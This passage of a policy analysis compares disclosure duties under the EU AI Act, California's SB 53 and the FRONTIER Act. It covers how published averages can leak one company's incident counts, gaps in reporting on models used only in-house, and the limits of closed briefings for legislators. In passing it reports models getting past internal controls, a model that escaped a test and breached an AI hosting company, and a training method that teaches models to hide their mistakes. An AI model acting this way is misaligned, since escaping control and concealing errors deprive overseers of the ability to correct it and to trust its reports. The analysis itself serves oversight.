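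The bill is also changing. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which states could keep laws that protect people better than federal law. Ten days later the new text still wasn't public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, confirmed on 2 December that there was no comprehensive federal law. Obernolte had hoped for a vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

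The table compares who would receive what. It uses the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| Reader | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary of training data | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | The same, plus redacted audits and outside reviews |
| Companies that build on the model | Capabilities, limits and integration | No separate documents | No separate documents |
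| Regulator | Technical documentation on request, serious incidents | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus unredacted copies |
| Legislators | No separate documents | Aggregated yearly report, possibly individual incident reports | Aggregated yearly report, emergency orders against developers |

### Averages that give a company away

Both American schemes rely on aggregation to inform legislators without exposing companies. This works badly when there are only a few companies.

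Suppose two developers each report how many times last year a model got past the company's internal controls. Company A had 8 such incidents and company B had 16, and the regulator publishes the average, 12. An outsider can't tell the companies apart. But A knows its own number, so it can calculate B's:

**b = 2 × 12 − 8 = 16**

B can calculate A's number in the same way. The average therefore hides each company's figure from everyone else, but not from the competitor the company wanted to keep it from.

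Now suppose five companies had 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 incidents. The average is still 12, and the total is 60. Company A can subtract its own 8, but it learns only that the other four had 52 between them. In general, if *n* companies have an average of *m*, a company with *a* incidents can work out that

**the others' total = n × m − a**

An average across five companies protects each company's figure better than an average across two, but there are still several ways to work out a figure. If the companies with 10, 12 and 14 incidents publish their own figures, A can subtract those and its own from the total to find that the last company had 16. Comparing averages from different years can also reveal a figure. Suppose a sixth company joins the next year, the first five report the same numbers as before, and the average rises to 14. The total has gone from 60 to 84, so the new company had 24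 incidents.

A total can also reveal one company's approximate figure if that figure is much larger than the rest. If five companies had 80, 10, 4, 3 and 3 incidents, the total would be 100. The company with 10 could subtract its own incidents and learn that the largest figure is at most 90, which is only 12.5% above the true one. A common rule in statistics offices is to withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest figure to within a set percentage. If that percentage were 15%, the regulator would have to withhold this total.

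The average of 20 incidents per company would mislead legislators, because four of the five companies had no more than 10. They would learn more from being told that one of the five companies had over half of all incidents. That company's rivals might guess which one it was, but they wouldn't get its exact number.

When there are only two companies, publishing a range instead of an exact average helps hide each company's figure from the other. If company A had 8 incidents and the regulator said that the average was between 10 and 15, A could conclude only that company B had between 12 and 22.

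Descriptions are harder to anonymise than numbers. If a yearly report left out OpenAI's name but said that a model had escaped from a test and broken into a company that hosts AI models, anyone who followed the news in July 2026 would still recognise the developer. If an incident is already public, the regulator might as well name the developer. If it isn't, the regulator may have to describe only the type of failure until the developer has fixed it.

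### Models that never leave the company

Many disclosure duties begin when a company releases a model, but UK AISI warns that companies use their strongest models in-house for months. Such duties can leave much of this use undisclosed. The EU's documentation rules, for example, apply to models that a developer places on the market and may not cover one it uses only for its own research.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to report dangerous incidents and be able to shut their systems down. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test and involved an unreleased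 model.

SB 53 might not have covered the breach either. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If the model was large enough for the FRONTIER Act to apply, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it had lost control.

The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, has a different gap. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would give the NSA access to powerful models and information about their training before their first release. The NSA might therefore learn nothing about a model that a company kept for itself, and a company could use a model internally for a year before asking for a review.

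Moving the reporting duty to an earlier stage doesn't always solve this. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that models keep changing after release, so it is hard to tell where development ends. A report due at regular intervals avoids the problem because its timing doesn't depend on release.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the state. The FRONTIER Act imposes almost the same duty, but the under secretary must approve any different schedule. It also requires the largest developers' outside reviewers to examine internal use, which matters because a company's summary is unreliable if its assessment was poor.

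Both sets of summaries are confidential, and neither law includes them in the yearly report to legislators, which covers only critical safety incidents. If a company gave an in-house model much more freedom and nothing went wrong, the legislature would not know, even though the regulator might. Reporting only incidents seems a mistake, because legislators can do more about a danger before an incident than after one.

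The yearly report could at least state how many companies use models internally that are clearly more capable than those they sell, and what kinds of work these models do without close supervision. A company has a fairly good reason to keep such a model secret for a few months, since a rival may learn that a new capability is possible. It has a weaker case for keeping secret what kinds of work the model does, now that Anthropic has voluntarily published the share of its research tasks in which Claude does most of the work.

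Employees are often outsiders' only source of information about a model that nobody outside the company can use. Bullock criticised the June draft because it protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. Using a dangerous model inside a company may be legal. He prefers another bill that would also protect people who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger to the public.

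### What legislators can do with a closed briefing

Some facts are too sensitive even for a carefully edited yearly report. Officials or companies can still brief legislators privately, which is much better than telling them nothing. A committee that knows about a dangerous training method can ask better questions, change a budget or pressure a regulator. It can also check whether a company's public statements are true.

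The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, though the executive branch has generally applied this to committees and not to every member who asks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Members who could only write letters about CAISI's halted reports may then lead committees that can issue subpoenas.

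Legislators who learn a secret can't easily use it to persuade anyone. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He couldn't explain what he meant, and Congress renewed the relevant powers. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden had good reason to know this was wrong but couldn't publicly say why.

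In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Some legislators had known this for years from briefings, but Congress ended the programme only in 2015, after voters, companies and the rest of Congress could discuss it. The briefings were therefore a poor substitute for public debate.

Closed briefings can also leave legislators without help to evaluate what they hear. After a briefing on another NSA programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult his staff. A legislator given a half-hour briefing on a new training method would have the same difficulty, and would hear about the method mainly from the company or agency that wants to keep it secret.

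Legislators have ways to publish what they know. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. In 2018 a committee of the British Parliament obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. These powers are useful against a company that hides a serious danger, but if legislators use them often, companies will share much less.

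It would be better to agree before a briefing on what legislators may repeat. The official could prepare a short public version and set a date for reviewing the rest. Cleared staff and at least one independent expert should be able to attend. If the legislators think the public version leaves out too much, the committee should be able to vote for a fuller one after giving the company a chance to object.

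The earlier example was a secret training method that teaches models to hide their mistakes. In the closed session, the committee could learn the developer's name, how the method works and which models it affected. Its members could then say in public that at least one leading developer has used such a method, and that no federal law required the developer to tell anyone. That would give the rest of Congress enough information to debate whether developers should have to report such methods.
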